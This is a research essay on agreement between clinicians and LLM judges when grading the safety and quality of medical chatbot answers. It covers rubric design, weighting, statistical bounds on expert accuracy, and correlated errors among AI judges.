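Comparing studies can't separate the effects of the graders, the rubric and the answers. A cleaner test is to ask the same graders different questions about the same answers. Fatyanosa, Erliana and colleagues (2026), in *IndoNutriQA*, did this with a dietitian and two nutritionists, who used a 1-to-5 scale to score 50 AI-generated answers about Indonesian patients' nutrition.

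| Question | Weighted kappa, one pair of raters | Alpha, all three raters |
|---|---|---|
| Is the answer factually right? | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Is it complete? | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Is it clinically safe? | 0.16 | 0.25 |

The three raters' average safety scores were 2.94, 3.88 and 4.66, a range of 1.72 points. The same raters agreed well on facts and completeness, so lack of expertise or careless reading can't easily explain the gap. They could judge those largely by comparing the chatbot's answer with a reference answer written by a nutritionist. For safety, they had to estimate how the chatbot's answer might affect a patient and decide how much risk was acceptable.

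Agreement also depended on the question in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025), a study of AI systems that look up documents before answering. Annotators' alpha was 0.93 for judging pairs of references and passages, 0.74 for completeness and 0.51 for whether individual statements were factual. The researchers attribute the lower agreement on factuality partly to differences in clinicians' knowledge and experience.

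In *Beyond the Flag* (2026), three psychiatrists independently sorted 20 social media posts into four levels of suicide risk instead of grading chatbot responses. Weighted kappa between pairs was 0.94 to 0.96, and no two labels for the same post were more than one level apart. The sample was small, but the result suggests that psychiatrists may agree about how much danger a person is in and still disagree about what a chatbot should say.

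### Why the results vary so much

Raters sometimes agree more about safety than about other qualities. In *Safety, accuracy, empathy and information quality of six large language models*, five raters coded the safety of 252 chatbot answers about diabetic kidney disease with a kappa of 0.85. A single rater's score had a reliability of 0.65 for accuracy and 0.55 for empathy. Agreement can also be high in mental health. *Psychological support for depression and anxiety across chronic illness contexts* reports a weighted kappa of 0.84 for the overall appropriateness of chatbot responses.

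| Study | Judgment | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Jafari and colleagues | Severity of harm, mental health | ICC 0.19 |
| Fatyanosa and colleagues | Clinical safety, nutrition | Alpha 0.25 |
| Borgohain and Mariathas | Whether a health response meets a criterion | Kappa about 0.37 (estimated) |
| Bentley and colleagues | Handling of suicide risk | Alpha 0.77 |
| *Psychological support for depression and anxiety across chronic illness contexts* | Appropriateness, mental health | Weighted kappa 0.84 |
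| *Safety, accuracy, empathy and information quality of six large language models* | Safety, kidney disease | Kappa 0.85 |

Some of the spread in agreement between studies comes from the statistics. Some studies used weighted kappas, and the responses may have varied more in some studies than in others. Pooling several questions can also raise the figure. If chatbots are usually supportive but often fail to ask about suicide, clinicians who merely recognise that pattern will agree beyond chance when the two questions are pooled. Pooling raises the figures for both HealthBench and VERA-MH.

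The graders' backgrounds probably matter too. Jafari and colleagues deliberately chose psychiatrists with different specialties, theoretical orientations and patients, which makes disagreement more likely. Bentley and colleagues used team leads and psychologists from one company, which makes it less likely. Neither study therefore gives a neutral estimate of how well clinicians in general would agree.

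The type of judgment is the best-supported explanation for the differences in agreement, because the same Indonesian raters made different types of judgment about the same answers. Graders agree more easily about things they can check in the text, such as a missing crisis number or a wrong dose, than about how an unknown person will react. The kidney-disease result would fit this explanation if its safety codes mainly covered visible errors, but a high kappa alone can't confirm that they did.

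### Chatbot responses and hospital records

These results do not show that clinicians agree better about chatbots than about hospital records. Reviewers of records commonly reach a kappa of 0.4 to 0.65 for adverse events, and a single judgment of whether a death was preventable has a reliability of about 0.25. The HealthBench estimate is just below 0.4, and the psychiatrists' figures for harm (0.16 and 0.19) are below 0.25. Agreement can also be low when clinicians are not judging AI or reading transcripts. Field trials of the American manual of psychiatric diagnoses, which both Jafari and colleagues and Borgohain and Mariathas cite, found a kappa of 0.28 for major depression.

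VERA-MH's 0.77 is higher than most results from record review, but agreement within a group can be much higher than agreement between groups, as it was among the Dutch record reviewers. Testing this for VERA-MH would require a second group of clinicians, from another organisation, to grade the same 90 conversations. Bentley and colleagues recommend using external clinicians in future work.

Record reviewers also know what happened to the patient, which can bias them in the same direction and so raise their agreement. People grading chatbot responses usually have no outcome to influence them, so a lower kappa does not necessarily mean their judgments are worse.

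## Do more specific rubrics make graders agree?

The psychiatrists who graded mental-health responses disagreed about disclaimers partly because their rubric allowed more than one standard. More specific criteria might reduce this kind of disagreement. If graders only have to check whether a response names a crisis line, they have less room for personal opinion, and anyone can see why a response failed. But they may agree more because they are answering an easier question. A response can name a crisis line and still be dangerous, and a model trained to satisfy the criteria may get worse in other ways.

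According to *Two-epoch cross-sectional case record review protocol comparing quality of care*, reviewers of medical records generally agree more when they check the records against fixed criteria than when they give an overall judgment. But critics object that reviews based on fixed criteria miss subtler aspects of care, and that the choice of criteria may be biased.

### Nurses with criteria, physicians without

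*Discrepancies between explicit and implicit review* (Weingart, Davis and colleagues, 2002) compared explicit review by nurses with implicit review by physicians, using the records of 1,025 patients aged 65 or over from 42 hospitals in California and Connecticut.

| Judgment | Kappa, surgical cases | Kappa, medical cases |
|---|---|---|
| Complications | 0.36 | 0.59 |
| Quality of care | 0.00 | 0.13 |

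When the physicians rejected a complication that the nurses had found, they said that it was insignificant, came from a related diagnosis or was already present on admission. When they dismissed a quality problem, they said that it was unavoidable, was a small lapse in otherwise satisfactory care or had led to no adverse outcome. A nurse with a checklist records that the staff omitted a step, but a physician who calls the lapse unavoidable is judging whether it could have been prevented, and one who says that nobody was hurt is judging injury. Weingart and colleagues suggest that physicians may not regard a lapse as substandard if it happens in every hospital.

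The disagreements ran in both directions, so the checklist wasn't simply stricter than the physicians. AHRQ's *Health Care Quality*, a summary from the US government's health research agency, gives the extremes. Among surgical patients who fell or broke a hip in hospital, nurses confirmed a quality problem but physicians did not in 52% of cases. For bleeding after a procedure, only the physicians confirmed a problem in 31% of cases.

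The study changed both the review method and the reviewers' profession, and the published kappas don't measure agreement between nurses. It therefore can't show whether criteria make graders agree, only that judgments based on a checklist can be nearly unrelated to an expert's opinion of the same care.

### Three ways to judge the same drug events

A better comparison has the same reviewers use each rubric. In *Methods for evaluating adverse drug event preventability in emergency department patients* (Woo, Cragg and colleagues, 2018), a pharmacist and a physician independently judged whether 1,356 injuries from medication were preventable, using three methods. Under the first, an injury was preventable if best medical practice would have avoided it. Under the second, it was preventable if it involved an error or a risk factor that nobody had addressed. The third was an algorithm that determined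 the rating from the answers to 18 questions.

| | Best practice | Error | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kappa between clinicians, preventable or not | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Kappa between clinicians, definitely or probably preventable | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Events rated preventable | 64.1% | 64.3% | 68.6% |
| Events rated definitely preventable | 6.4% | 6.9% | 45.2% |

The clinicians agreed no better about preventability when they used the algorithm than when they used a definition that relied on their expertise. This may be partly because they rated each event by all three methods, so an opinion formed with one method could carry over to the others. Assigning events to methods at random would have been a stronger test.

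Kappa between the methods was much higher, at 0.88 to 0.99, but it was calculated from ratings the clinicians had agreed on after discussion. Since the same clinicians applied all three methods, these values don't show that separate teams using different methods would agree.

The algorithm's questions may be another reason it didn't help. One of them, "Was any drug involved inappropriate for the patient's clinical condition?", still asked for an opinion. Others left no room for opinion, and the clinicians objected to the results. A toxic drug level or an abnormal laboratory test automatically made an event "definitely preventable". For patients taking warfarin, a blood thinner, a test result outside the target range was enough, even if an unpredictable illness might have caused it. Two clinicians could therefore agree about the test result and both reject the algorithm's conclusion.

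People who write criteria repeatedly have to decide whether to leave a difficult judgment in. Graders will still disagree about it if it stays, but removing it may lead them to agree on an answer that none of them believes.

### Which criteria LLM judges agree on

Doshi (2026), in *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk*, measured agreement separately for six kinds of risky language. Six small language models each answered the same 200 questions from real patients. Three LLM judges scored each of the 1,200 responses from 0 to 5 for how much harm could follow if the patient acted on it.

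| What the judges looked for | Alpha for severity |
|---|---|
| Doses | 0.71 |
| Advice on how urgently to seek care | 0.66 |
| Warnings against combining two drugs | 0.62 |
| Instructions to start, stop or change a treatment | 0.53 |
| Definite medical claims without a hedge | 0.31 |
| Advice involving high-risk drugs, such as insulin | 0.19 |

Doshi's explanation is that the first four categories have verbal markers, such as "mg" or "call 911", while the last two require clinical judgment. Human graders likewise agree more about what they can check in the text. But the last two categories came with some of the most mechanical instructions in the rubric. For high-risk drugs, the judges had a list of drug classes. For unhedged claims, they had a list of approved hedges, including "may", "often" and "typically", and could flag a claim only if none appeared in the same or next sentence.

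Even with the lists, a judge had to decide which statements were definite medical claims and whether a response gave advice about a drug or only mentioned it. The drug list also had gaps. Doshi gives a question about Saxenda, a weight-loss injection, as an example that could trigger the high-risk category, but Saxenda doesn't belong to any of the classes on the list. One judge might follow the list while another relied on its training. If few responses involved high-risk drugs, that would also have lowered alpha.

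The judges also differed in strictness. Averaged across the six models, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored unhedged claims at about 0.4, Claude Haiku 3.5 at 0.8, and GPT-4o-mini at 0.9. All three had the same rubric, so explicit instructions did not remove the difference.

The study has no clinicians' ratings to compare the scores with, so high agreement on the other categories doesn't prove that the scores reflect how dangerous the responses are. A precise criterion can also fail to measure what it was meant to. Under the hedging rule, a chatbot that told someone with chest pain that such pain is "typically" harmless would not count as overconfident, although graders might still flag the response under the urgency category.

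### Criteria written for a single prompt

General criteria have to cover every possible conversation, but criteria can also be written for a single prompt. *Beyond Binary Labels* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), from Tencent and Beijing Normal University, presents DiagSafe, a safety benchmark with a separate rubric for each of its 3,489 prompts. A language model called Hy3 wrote the rubrics. Each rubric covers an average of 4.5 specific harms and lists exemptions for each harm, such as general safety education. A response is unsafe if it includes any of these harms and no exemption applies.

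The researchers tested the approach by comparing LLM judges' verdicts with the majority label from three human experts, who labelled 236 responses as safe or unsafe. The judges had a general instruction to decide whether the response was harmful, the written policy for that type of risk, or the criteria for that prompt.

| Judge | General instruction | Policy for the risk type | Criteria for the prompt |
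|---|---|---|---|
| Hy3 | 87.3% | 86.9% | 95.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 85.2% | 84.7% | 90.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.5% | 82.6% | 89.4% |

The prompt-specific criteria also made the judges agree more with one another. Kappa between pairs of judges was 0.83 to 0.86, compared with 0.56 to 0.77 under the general instruction.

Hy3 wrote the criteria and was also the most accurate judge, so its own wording may have been easier for it to apply. The criteria eliminated 63% of its mismatches with the human labels, compared with 46% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 34% for Qwen3.5-9B. But the other two judges also improved, so Hy3's authorship can't explain the whole effect.

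The experts who provided the human labels saw the policy for the risk type but not the prompt's rubric or the judges' verdicts. However, Hy3 had written the rubrics from the same policies, so the experts and the judges were applying a common standard. The 95% figure shows how well the rubrics convey that standard to a judge, but not whether the standard is right.

The sample also included only five responses on which the three experts disagreed; they gave the same label to the other 97.9%. The result is good evidence that specific criteria help LLM judges with cases people already agree on, but five responses are far too few to show whether the criteria help with contested ones.

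Judges given the policy alone did no better overall than those with the general instruction, so the gain probably came from working out in advance what the policy means for each prompt. Similarly, *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) reports that when LLM judges had the official answer to an exam question, removing the detailed criteria and score levels made no measurable difference. A contested safety question has no official answer, so whoever writes the rubric has to supply one.

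### When clearer wording fixes the wrong reading

Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested whether a language model could improve a rubric without human labels. Five LLM judges applied rubrics for news summaries, dialogue and HealthBench's medical conversations, and an editing model rewrote the clauses on which they disagreed most. For news summaries, agreement between the judges (alpha) rose from 0.58 to 0.65. It was 0.57 when the model rewrote the same number of other clauses, so the gain depended on which clauses were rewritten. Yet the judges' agreement with human experts did not detectably change.

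The likely reason is that an unclear clause can be read in several ways, and the editing model had no information about which reading the experts held. Its edits could make all the judges adopt the same reading, but that reading could still be wrong. Han and Kim therefore suggest using disagreement to find unclear clauses, and using human labels or the original instructions to decide what those clauses should mean.

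On HealthBench the rewriting did not raise agreement, but this was a weak test because the model edited only 5 of the 34 criteria, which covered 15% of the cases. A preliminary check also showed that two judges can agree and both be wrong. One criterion fails any response that asks the user follow-up questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that a response consisting entirely of such questions should fail, but then recorded the criterion as met. GPT-6 Luna also passed the response.

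Adding detail to a rubric can also reduce agreement. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, found that representative examples and added context tended to increase agreement between LLM judges and human graders, while more complex criteria tended to reduce it. The effect also depended on the judge. When the researchers added context and examples to the word-choice criterion for one set of student essays, GPT-4o's rank correlation with the human scores rose from 0.45 to 0.55, but Llama 3.1's fell from 0.55 to 0.51.

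### The same reply under four criteria

Suppose a user tells a chatbot, "I just want everything to stop." The chatbot says that this sounds exhausting, suggests some rest and encourages the user to talk to a friend tomorrow. Two clinicians have to decide whether the reply is safe. The first says yes, because nothing in it could help or encourage the user to self-harm. The second says no, because the user may be suicidal and the chatbot didn't ask about this.

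Now they grade the same reply on four specific criteria. They agree on all four, since they can find each answer in the text. But a developer who needs one score still has to decide how much each criterion counts.

| Criterion | Met? | Equal weights | First clinician's weights | Second clinician's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives no information about methods | Yes | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Does not encourage self-harm | Yes | 1 | 4 | 2 |
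| Asks about suicidal thoughts | No | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Directs the user to professional or crisis help | No | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| **Score** | | **50%** | **80%** | **40%** |

With a pass mark of 60%, the reply passes under the first clinician's weights and fails under the second's, so their original disagreement remains even though they agree on every criterion.

Published rubrics differ in the same way. The DiagSafe criteria for a prompt asking about suicide methods cover methods, lethal doses, planning and encouragement, and specify that a lack of empathy or crisis resources does not make a response unsafe. The reply above passes by that standard. VERA-MH's clinicians judge whether the chatbot asked about the risk and guided the user to human care, so they would probably mark the reply down on both counts. The benchmarks serve different purposes, but a reader could take either result as a measure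 of how safely a chatbot handles suicide.

### Who chooses the criteria

Weighting criteria equally is also a choice. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) points out that several minor criteria can then outweigh an essential one, and that overlapping criteria reward the same thing repeatedly. In the example, splitting the first criterion into three (naming a method, giving a dose and obtaining the means) would raise the equally weighted score for the same reply from 50% to 67%.

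Huynh and colleagues avoided weighting their essay criteria by importance by counting one essay as better than another only if it was at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. This rule often leaves pairs unranked. For example, it could not rank a reply that asks about suicide but offers no crisis line against one that offers a crisis line but does not ask about suicide.

When a rubric leaves judges to decide how much each criterion counts, their differences in strictness return. *Judging the Judges* (2026) describes a rubric with an essential item requiring the response to say that a child's refusal to donate bone marrow should stand. The response argued that overriding the refusal could be justified. The item was clear, but judges could still differ widely over how many points to deduct for directly violating it. Judges also don't agree much better on the most important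 criteria. Rao and Callison-Burch's *Autorubric* (2026) reports a kappa between two LLM judges of 0.53 for core criteria, 0.57 for supporting ones and 0.48 for nice-to-have ones.

Moving the dispute into the rubric helps because other people can then see it. When graders answer only "is it safe?", their different standards are scattered across thousands of verdicts. If the rubric states its weights, a clinician can object to them, and a developer can report the score under more than one set of weights.

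The disadvantage of more specific rubrics is that a few writers' opinions affect every verdict. If they leave out a criterion for asking about suicide, all the graders will ignore it, and neither a high kappa nor a larger panel will reveal the omission. The choice of criteria can matter a great deal, since in HealthBench the criterion already explains more of the variation in verdicts than the physician's identity does.

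Having a second expert approve a rubric is only a partial check. For *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of legal and financial questions, experts wrote criteria and gave each a weight from −10 to 10. Independent experts later endorsed 93.9% of the criteria. But reviewers can accept a reasonable criterion more easily than they can notice a missing one, and two experts could approve each other's lists even if the lists were very different. A stronger test would be to have two teams separately write criteria and weights for the same prompts, then count the responses that pass one rubric and fail the other.

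## Does expert disagreement limit how good an LLM judge can be?

Developers usually test an LLM judge by comparing its verdicts with those of experts. If the experts disagree, no judge can match them all, so some researchers have proposed that software can't be more accurate than human reviewers are consistent. *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016) took as its main hypothesis that agreement between human annotators approximates an upper limit on the performance of software that detects the sentiment of tweets. Borgohain and Mariathas likewise describe physicians' disagreement as a structural ceiling on performance in HealthBench.

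The idea that expert disagreement limits how good an LLM judge can be conflates three limits: how often the judge can match one expert, match a panel's verdict, and be right about the harm itself. Disagreement directly limits how well a judge can match the experts. A judge can still be right more often than they are, but disagreement makes this much harder to measure.

### Matching an expert and being right

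Suppose that every response is either safe or unsafe, and that each expert gives the right verdict with probability $p$, independently of the others. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

$$A = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

If two experts agree 74% of the time, the probability $p$ that each is right is about 0.85. Agreement alone can't rule out a $p$ of about 0.15, where the experts are usually wrong, because it gives the same agreement rate. With $p$ at 0.85, a perfect judge would match a single expert 85% of the time. The majority of three experts is right with probability $p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$, so a perfect judge would match the panel about 94% of the time.

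A judge with accuracy $q$ matches an expert with accuracy $p$ with probability $qp + (1-q)(1-p)$. Replacing $p$ with the panel's accuracy gives the probability that the judge matches the panel.

| Judge's accuracy | Matches one expert | Matches a majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 85% | 94% |
| 95% | 81% | 89% |
| 85% (same as one expert) | 74% | 80% |
| 75% | 67% | 72% |

In this model, a judge as accurate as one expert agrees with an expert 74% of the time, the same rate at which two experts agree with each other. A more accurate judge agrees with an expert more often, so its agreement rate can exceed the rate between experts. But if the developer treats one expert's verdicts as the truth, even a perfect judge appears to be wrong 15% of the time.

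The model overstates the accuracy of panels because it treats all responses as equally hard to judge. In HealthBench, physicians mostly agreed about clearly good or bad responses and split on borderline ones. In an extreme case of this pattern, experts would always be right about the easy 48% of responses and toss a coin for the other 52%. Two experts would still agree 74% of the time, but each would be right only 74% of the time. A majority of three would do no better, because a majority of three coin tosses is no more accurate than one toss. A perfect judge and a judge that tossed a coin for every hard response would both match each expert 74% of the time, so no comparison with these experts could distinguish the two judges.

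### A bound on the experts' accuracy

*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) derives an upper limit on experts' accuracy from a weaker assumption than independent errors, namely that when one annotator is right, another is at least as likely to be right as usual. The probability that both are right is then at least the product of their accuracies, and they agree at least as often as both are right. So if two experts have the same accuracy $p$ and agree at rate $A$, then $p^2 \le A$. Agreement of 74% therefore implies an accuracy of at most $\sqrt{0.74}$, or about 86%.

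For $K$ annotators who may differ in accuracy, the bound on their average accuracy is

$$\bar{p} \le \sqrt{\frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} A_{ij}}$$

where $A_{ij}$ is how often annotators $i$ and $j$ agree, and each annotator agrees with themselves 100% of the time. Three experts who agree 74% of the time in every pair could therefore be right up to 91% of the time on average. Leaving out the self-agreement gives 86% again, which Xu and colleagues use as an approximation for large panels. It can fail for small ones. An expert who is always right and a colleague who is right 74% of the time will agree on 74% of cases, yet their average accuracy is 87%.

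The bound applies to the experts, not to the judge, and it gives no minimum, since experts can share a misconception.

Xu and colleagues also show that a model's agreement with a panel is a lower bound on the model's accuracy if, when the panel is wrong, the model is more likely to give the right answer than any particular wrong one. For yes/no verdicts, this means the model must be right on more than half of the items the panel gets wrong. They looked for models whose lower bound exceeded the human upper bound. In one task, five annotators per item decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The annotators' average accuracy could be at most 90.4%, while the best model matched their combined labels 91.9% of the time. If the assumptions hold, that model was more accurate than the average annotator, even though the only evidence came from annotators who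 disagreed.

The condition held in two tests with known answers, in which people and image-recognition models picked out the most common colour or shape in a picture. It is less safe to assume for a judge that learned from experts like those on the panel. Suppose the panel is wrong about 20 of 100 responses, and the judge repeats 18 of those mistakes and matches the panel on 78 of the other 80. The judge then agrees with the panel 96% of the time but is right only 80% of the time. Xu and colleagues recommend checking the assumptions on a small set of items with true answers, but graders of chatbot responses usually don't have true answers.

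### When experts hold different standards

These calculations assume that each response has a right answer. But the psychiatrists who disagreed about disclaimers had different standards and weren't simply making mistakes. Suppose two experts apply their own standards perfectly, but the standards conflict on 26% of responses, so the experts again agree 74% of the time. A judge that adopted one expert's standard would match that expert every time and the other 74% of the time. No judge could average more than 87% agreement with the two experts, because it can match only one of them on each disputed response.

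That 87% is close to the 85% that a perfect judge would achieve if the experts shared a standard and made independent mistakes. A developer therefore can't tell from the agreement figures whether the experts are making independent mistakes or applying different standards. A larger panel helps only with independent mistakes. If clinicians in general are evenly split between two standards, two randomly chosen panels of three will give opposite verdicts on the disputed responses half the time.

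Some disputes involve both a question of fact and a policy choice. Reviewers may disagree about whether a reply makes self-harm more likely, which is a factual question even if nobody has the data to answer it, and also about how much risk a chatbot may take to keep a distressed person talking. A developer can choose how much risk to allow, publish that policy and measure how accurately the judge applies it, but the result would be accuracy only under that policy.

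### Agreeing as well as the experts do

Under a common test, a judge is validated once it agrees with experts about as well as they agree with each other. HealthBench's grader, GPT-4.1, passes this test, with a macro F1 of 0.709 for agreement with physicians. Borgohain and Mariathas report agreement of 55% to 75% both between physicians and between the model and physicians.

The F1 score for a verdict is the same measure as the positive agreement in the Dutch study of hospital deaths. It measures how often one grader gave the verdict when the other did. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", so the rarer verdict counts as much as the common one. If both graders mark the same share of criteria as met, macro F1 equals $(1+\kappa)/2$. Chance-level agreement then gives a macro F1 of 0.5, and a macro F1 of 0.709 corresponds to a kappa of about 0.42.

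Li, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework*, report the HealthBench ranges as macro F1, although they look like percent agreement. The scores are 0.572 to 0.706 between model and physician, and 0.569 to 0.730 between physicians. On that measure, the bottom of each range is only a little better than chance.

Under the simple model, a judge that passes this test is about as accurate as one expert. In the earlier example, that is 85%, compared with 94% for a panel of three. A judge can also pass while making different mistakes from the experts. In *ClinConsensus*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) had two groups of physicians and several LLM judges apply yes/no criteria to answers about Chinese medical cases, with 82,500 decisions per group.

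| Comparison | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| One physician group with the other | 0.772 |
| GPT-5.1 with the physicians | 0.759 |
| Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with the physicians | 0.777 |
| Qwen3-8B after training on physicians' labels | 0.826 |

GPT-5.1 agreed with the physicians almost as much as they agreed with each other, but it marked only 36.9% of the criteria as met, compared with 51.0% and 54.3% for the two physician groups. If the criteria were safety requirements, GPT-5.1's judgments would give a failure rate of 63%, compared with 46% to 49% for the physicians'. Zheng and colleagues knew that GPT-5.1 was strict and chose it partly to keep the benchmark's scores conservative. They also found that the rankings differed less between judges than the scores did, with GPT-5.1 and the trained judge sharing four of their top five models.

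The trained judge agreed with the physicians better than they agreed with each other, which would be impossible if the physicians' agreement with each other limited how well a judge could agree with them. The judge may have learned how physicians typically read each criterion without learning their individual lapses. But although the test used answers from models excluded from training, the cases may have appeared in training, so the judge may already have seen how physicians applied those criteria.

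### Panels, missed harm and easy baselines

An LLM judge can look better when it is compared with a panel's consensus than with individual experts. In the VERA-MH study of suicide risk, GPT-4o had an alpha of 0.81 with the clinicians' consensus, and the clinicians had an alpha of 0.77 with each other. This doesn't show that GPT-4o was more reliable than a clinician, because a consensus is less noisy than one clinician's ratings. In the simple model, a judge as good as one expert matches another expert 74% of the time and a panel of three 80%. Comparing pairs of individual ratings is fairer. Out of 1,350 pairs in each comparison, the clinicians differed from each other in 229, and GPT-4o differed from a clinician in 232. Adding GPT-4o as another rater left alpha almost unchanged, at 0.76.

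That is a good result, but overall agreement is a poor measure of how often a judge makes dangerous errors. The four judges that Bentley and colleagues tested missed between 15% and 23% of the behaviours that the clinicians' consensus rated "high potential for harm" (a sensitivity of 77% to 85%). Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest agreement with the consensus (alpha 0.82) but the lowest sensitivity, while GPT-5.2 had the highest sensitivity despite lower agreement (0.78). The differences in agreement were well within the margin of error, but a developer who chose a judge by agreement alone would have picked the one that missed the most high-harm behaviours.

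GPT-4o's mistakes also cancelled out overall, with 6.6% of its ratings harsher than the consensus and 6.6% more lenient. But its mistakes were more often harsh on guiding users to human care (13.3% harsher, 5.3% more lenient) and more often lenient on respecting the limits of AI (15.8% more lenient, 11.8% harsher).

The judge in *MHSafeEval* had high agreement with two experts but a low kappa, because the experts considered most of the dialogues harmful. The published percentages imply that the first expert called 82 of 91 dialogues harmful. A judge that called every dialogue harmful would have matched that expert 90% of the time, compared with 87% for the real judge. The real judge flagged as harmful five of the nine dialogues that the first expert considered harmless, and 14 of the 23 that the second expert did.

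The reported rate of harm probably also depends heavily on which LLM is the judge. When the researchers had a second LLM re-judge the chatbots' replies, it agreed with the first on only 41% to 62% of them, depending on which chatbot had written them. For a yes/no question, that is about as often as two coin tosses would match. The researchers ran this comparison to check whether judges favour models from their own developer, and found no sign of it.

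The best evidence that an LLM judge can match a panel better than an individual expert does comes from *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026). It compared an automated grader with three physicians on 1,296 yes/no judgments. The grader had a macro F1 of 0.930 against the physicians' majority. The physicians averaged 0.904 when each was compared with the other two, with a fourth physician settling disagreements between those two. The references differ, but both combine the views of up to three physicians, so neither was clearly easier to match.

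Both the grader and the physicians did best on calculations (0.968 and 0.962). They scored lower (0.848 and 0.801) on judging whether an answer had applied the evidence correctly to the patient. Zhao and colleagues warn against treating the grader's higher score there as an advantage, because the right verdicts were ambiguous. All the answers came from one model, so the result may not hold for other models.

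### Four judges and two clinicians

Agreement among LLM judges doesn't show that they agree with experts. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 HealthBench conversations and had four models respond. A good response would acknowledge the missing information, express uncertainty or ask a question. The same four models then judged all 200 responses, and two independent clinicians judged a sample of 50.

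One clinician approved 52% of the sample and the other approved 70%, and they agreed on 74% of it. The four LLM judges approved between 66% and 84%. All four were significantly more lenient than the stricter clinician, but only GPT-5.5 was clearly more lenient than the other.

The clinicians' agreement is the same as in the worked example, but their disagreements don't fit its assumption of equal, independent errors. Their approval rates imply that in 11 of the 13 disputed cases, the lenient clinician approved a response that the stricter one rejected. If both directions had been equally likely, a split this uneven would occur only about 2% of the time, though that figure is rough because some of the responses answered the same prompt. Afrasyab suggests that the clinicians may have had different but defensible policies, one of clarifying before advising and the other of giving conditional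 safety advice while admitting uncertainty.

Combining the judges didn't reliably bring them closer to either clinician.

| Who must approve the response | Kappa with the stricter clinician | Kappa with the more lenient clinician |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 alone | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| Grok 4.3 alone | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| At least two of the four judges | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| At least three of the four | 0.39 | 0.33 |
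| All four | 0.56 | 0.38 |

The confidence intervals overlap widely, so the table can't establish which rule is best, but it does suggest why voting didn't help. By the stricter clinician's standard, GPT-5.5 wrongly approved 17 responses and the two-judge rule wrongly approved 16, and each wrongly rejected one. Voting cancels errors that run in opposite directions, but nearly all of these were wrong approvals. Requiring all four judges to approve cut the wrong approvals to eight, probably because the stricter rule offsets the judges' leniency. That rule had no such advantage when judged by the more lenient clinician's standard. Even when all four judges approved a response, the stricter clinician rejected it about a quarter of the time.

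The sample was small, and the deletions were sometimes clumsy. Afrasyab checked the 33 prompts and found that 14 were still answerable, so a confident reply to those wasn't necessarily unsafe. When Afrasyab excluded the answerable and administrative prompts, the gap between the judges and the clinicians widened.

### Why judges that share errors agree

Suppose two judges are each wrong about 20 of 100 responses. If their errors are independent, they will agree on about 68% of the responses. If they share 16 of those errors, they will agree on 92%. Anyone who assumed independence would infer from 92% agreement that each judge was 96% accurate, when the true figure is 80%.

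LLM judges do share errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges, which made the ten worth only about 3.5 independent ones. The usual formula for the effective number of correlated measurements gives the same result:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho} = \frac{10}{1 + 9 \times 0.21} \approx 3.5$$

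With this correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than five independent ones. Errors were more strongly correlated among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies. In up to 28% of comparisons between AI systems, one system looked significantly better only because the analysis ignored the shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that more accurate models had more similar errors, as did models from the same developer. Replacing weak judges with strong ones may therefore improve each verdict but make a panel's agreement less informative.

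*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that LLMs and decision models, a different type of judge, agreed with each other more than with human labels. The LLMs repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. Possible reasons include an overly literal reading of the rubric, conventions that human raters follow but never wrote down, similar training, and a tendency to avoid top scores. Some of the supposed errors may also be cases where the human raters disagreed. The data couldn't distinguish between these explanations.

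A judge can also share blind spots with the chatbot it grades. If neither has learned that two drugs interact dangerously, the chatbot may recommend them together and the judge may approve. The scoping review by Li and colleagues found that 36 of 49 healthcare studies used judges from OpenAI's GPT family, and 13 involved no human experts. Where experts took part, the median number was three. A judge may also favour its own output. In Afrasyab's study, GPT-5.5 judged 14% of its own responses to be overconfident, while the other three judges put the figure at 30%. About a third of that gap came from GPT-5.5's leniency towards every model.

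### Accepting more than one verdict

If reasonable experts can reach different verdicts on the same response, a test that allows only one right answer may select the wrong LLM judge. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) proposes asking raters to select every verdict they consider reasonable. A rater who thinks a response could reasonably be called either "safe" or "unsafe" can then choose both. The usual forced-choice format makes that rater pick one, and the pick may reflect habit more than judgment.

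Consider 100 responses, of which 20 are arguable. When forced to choose, the experts call the arguable ones safe.

| Responses | Experts' forced choice | Cautious judge | Careless judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 clearly safe | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| 20 clearly unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe for 10, safe for 10 |
| 20 arguable | Safe | Unsafe | Safe |
| Agreement with the forced choice | | 80% | 90% |
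| Verdicts that experts consider reasonable | | 100% | 90% |

The usual test would select the careless judge, which missed half of the clearly unsafe responses. Guerdan and colleagues found a similar problem when they had five commercial LLMs judge whether online comments were toxic. The usual method selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one selected after accounting for multiple reasonable ratings.

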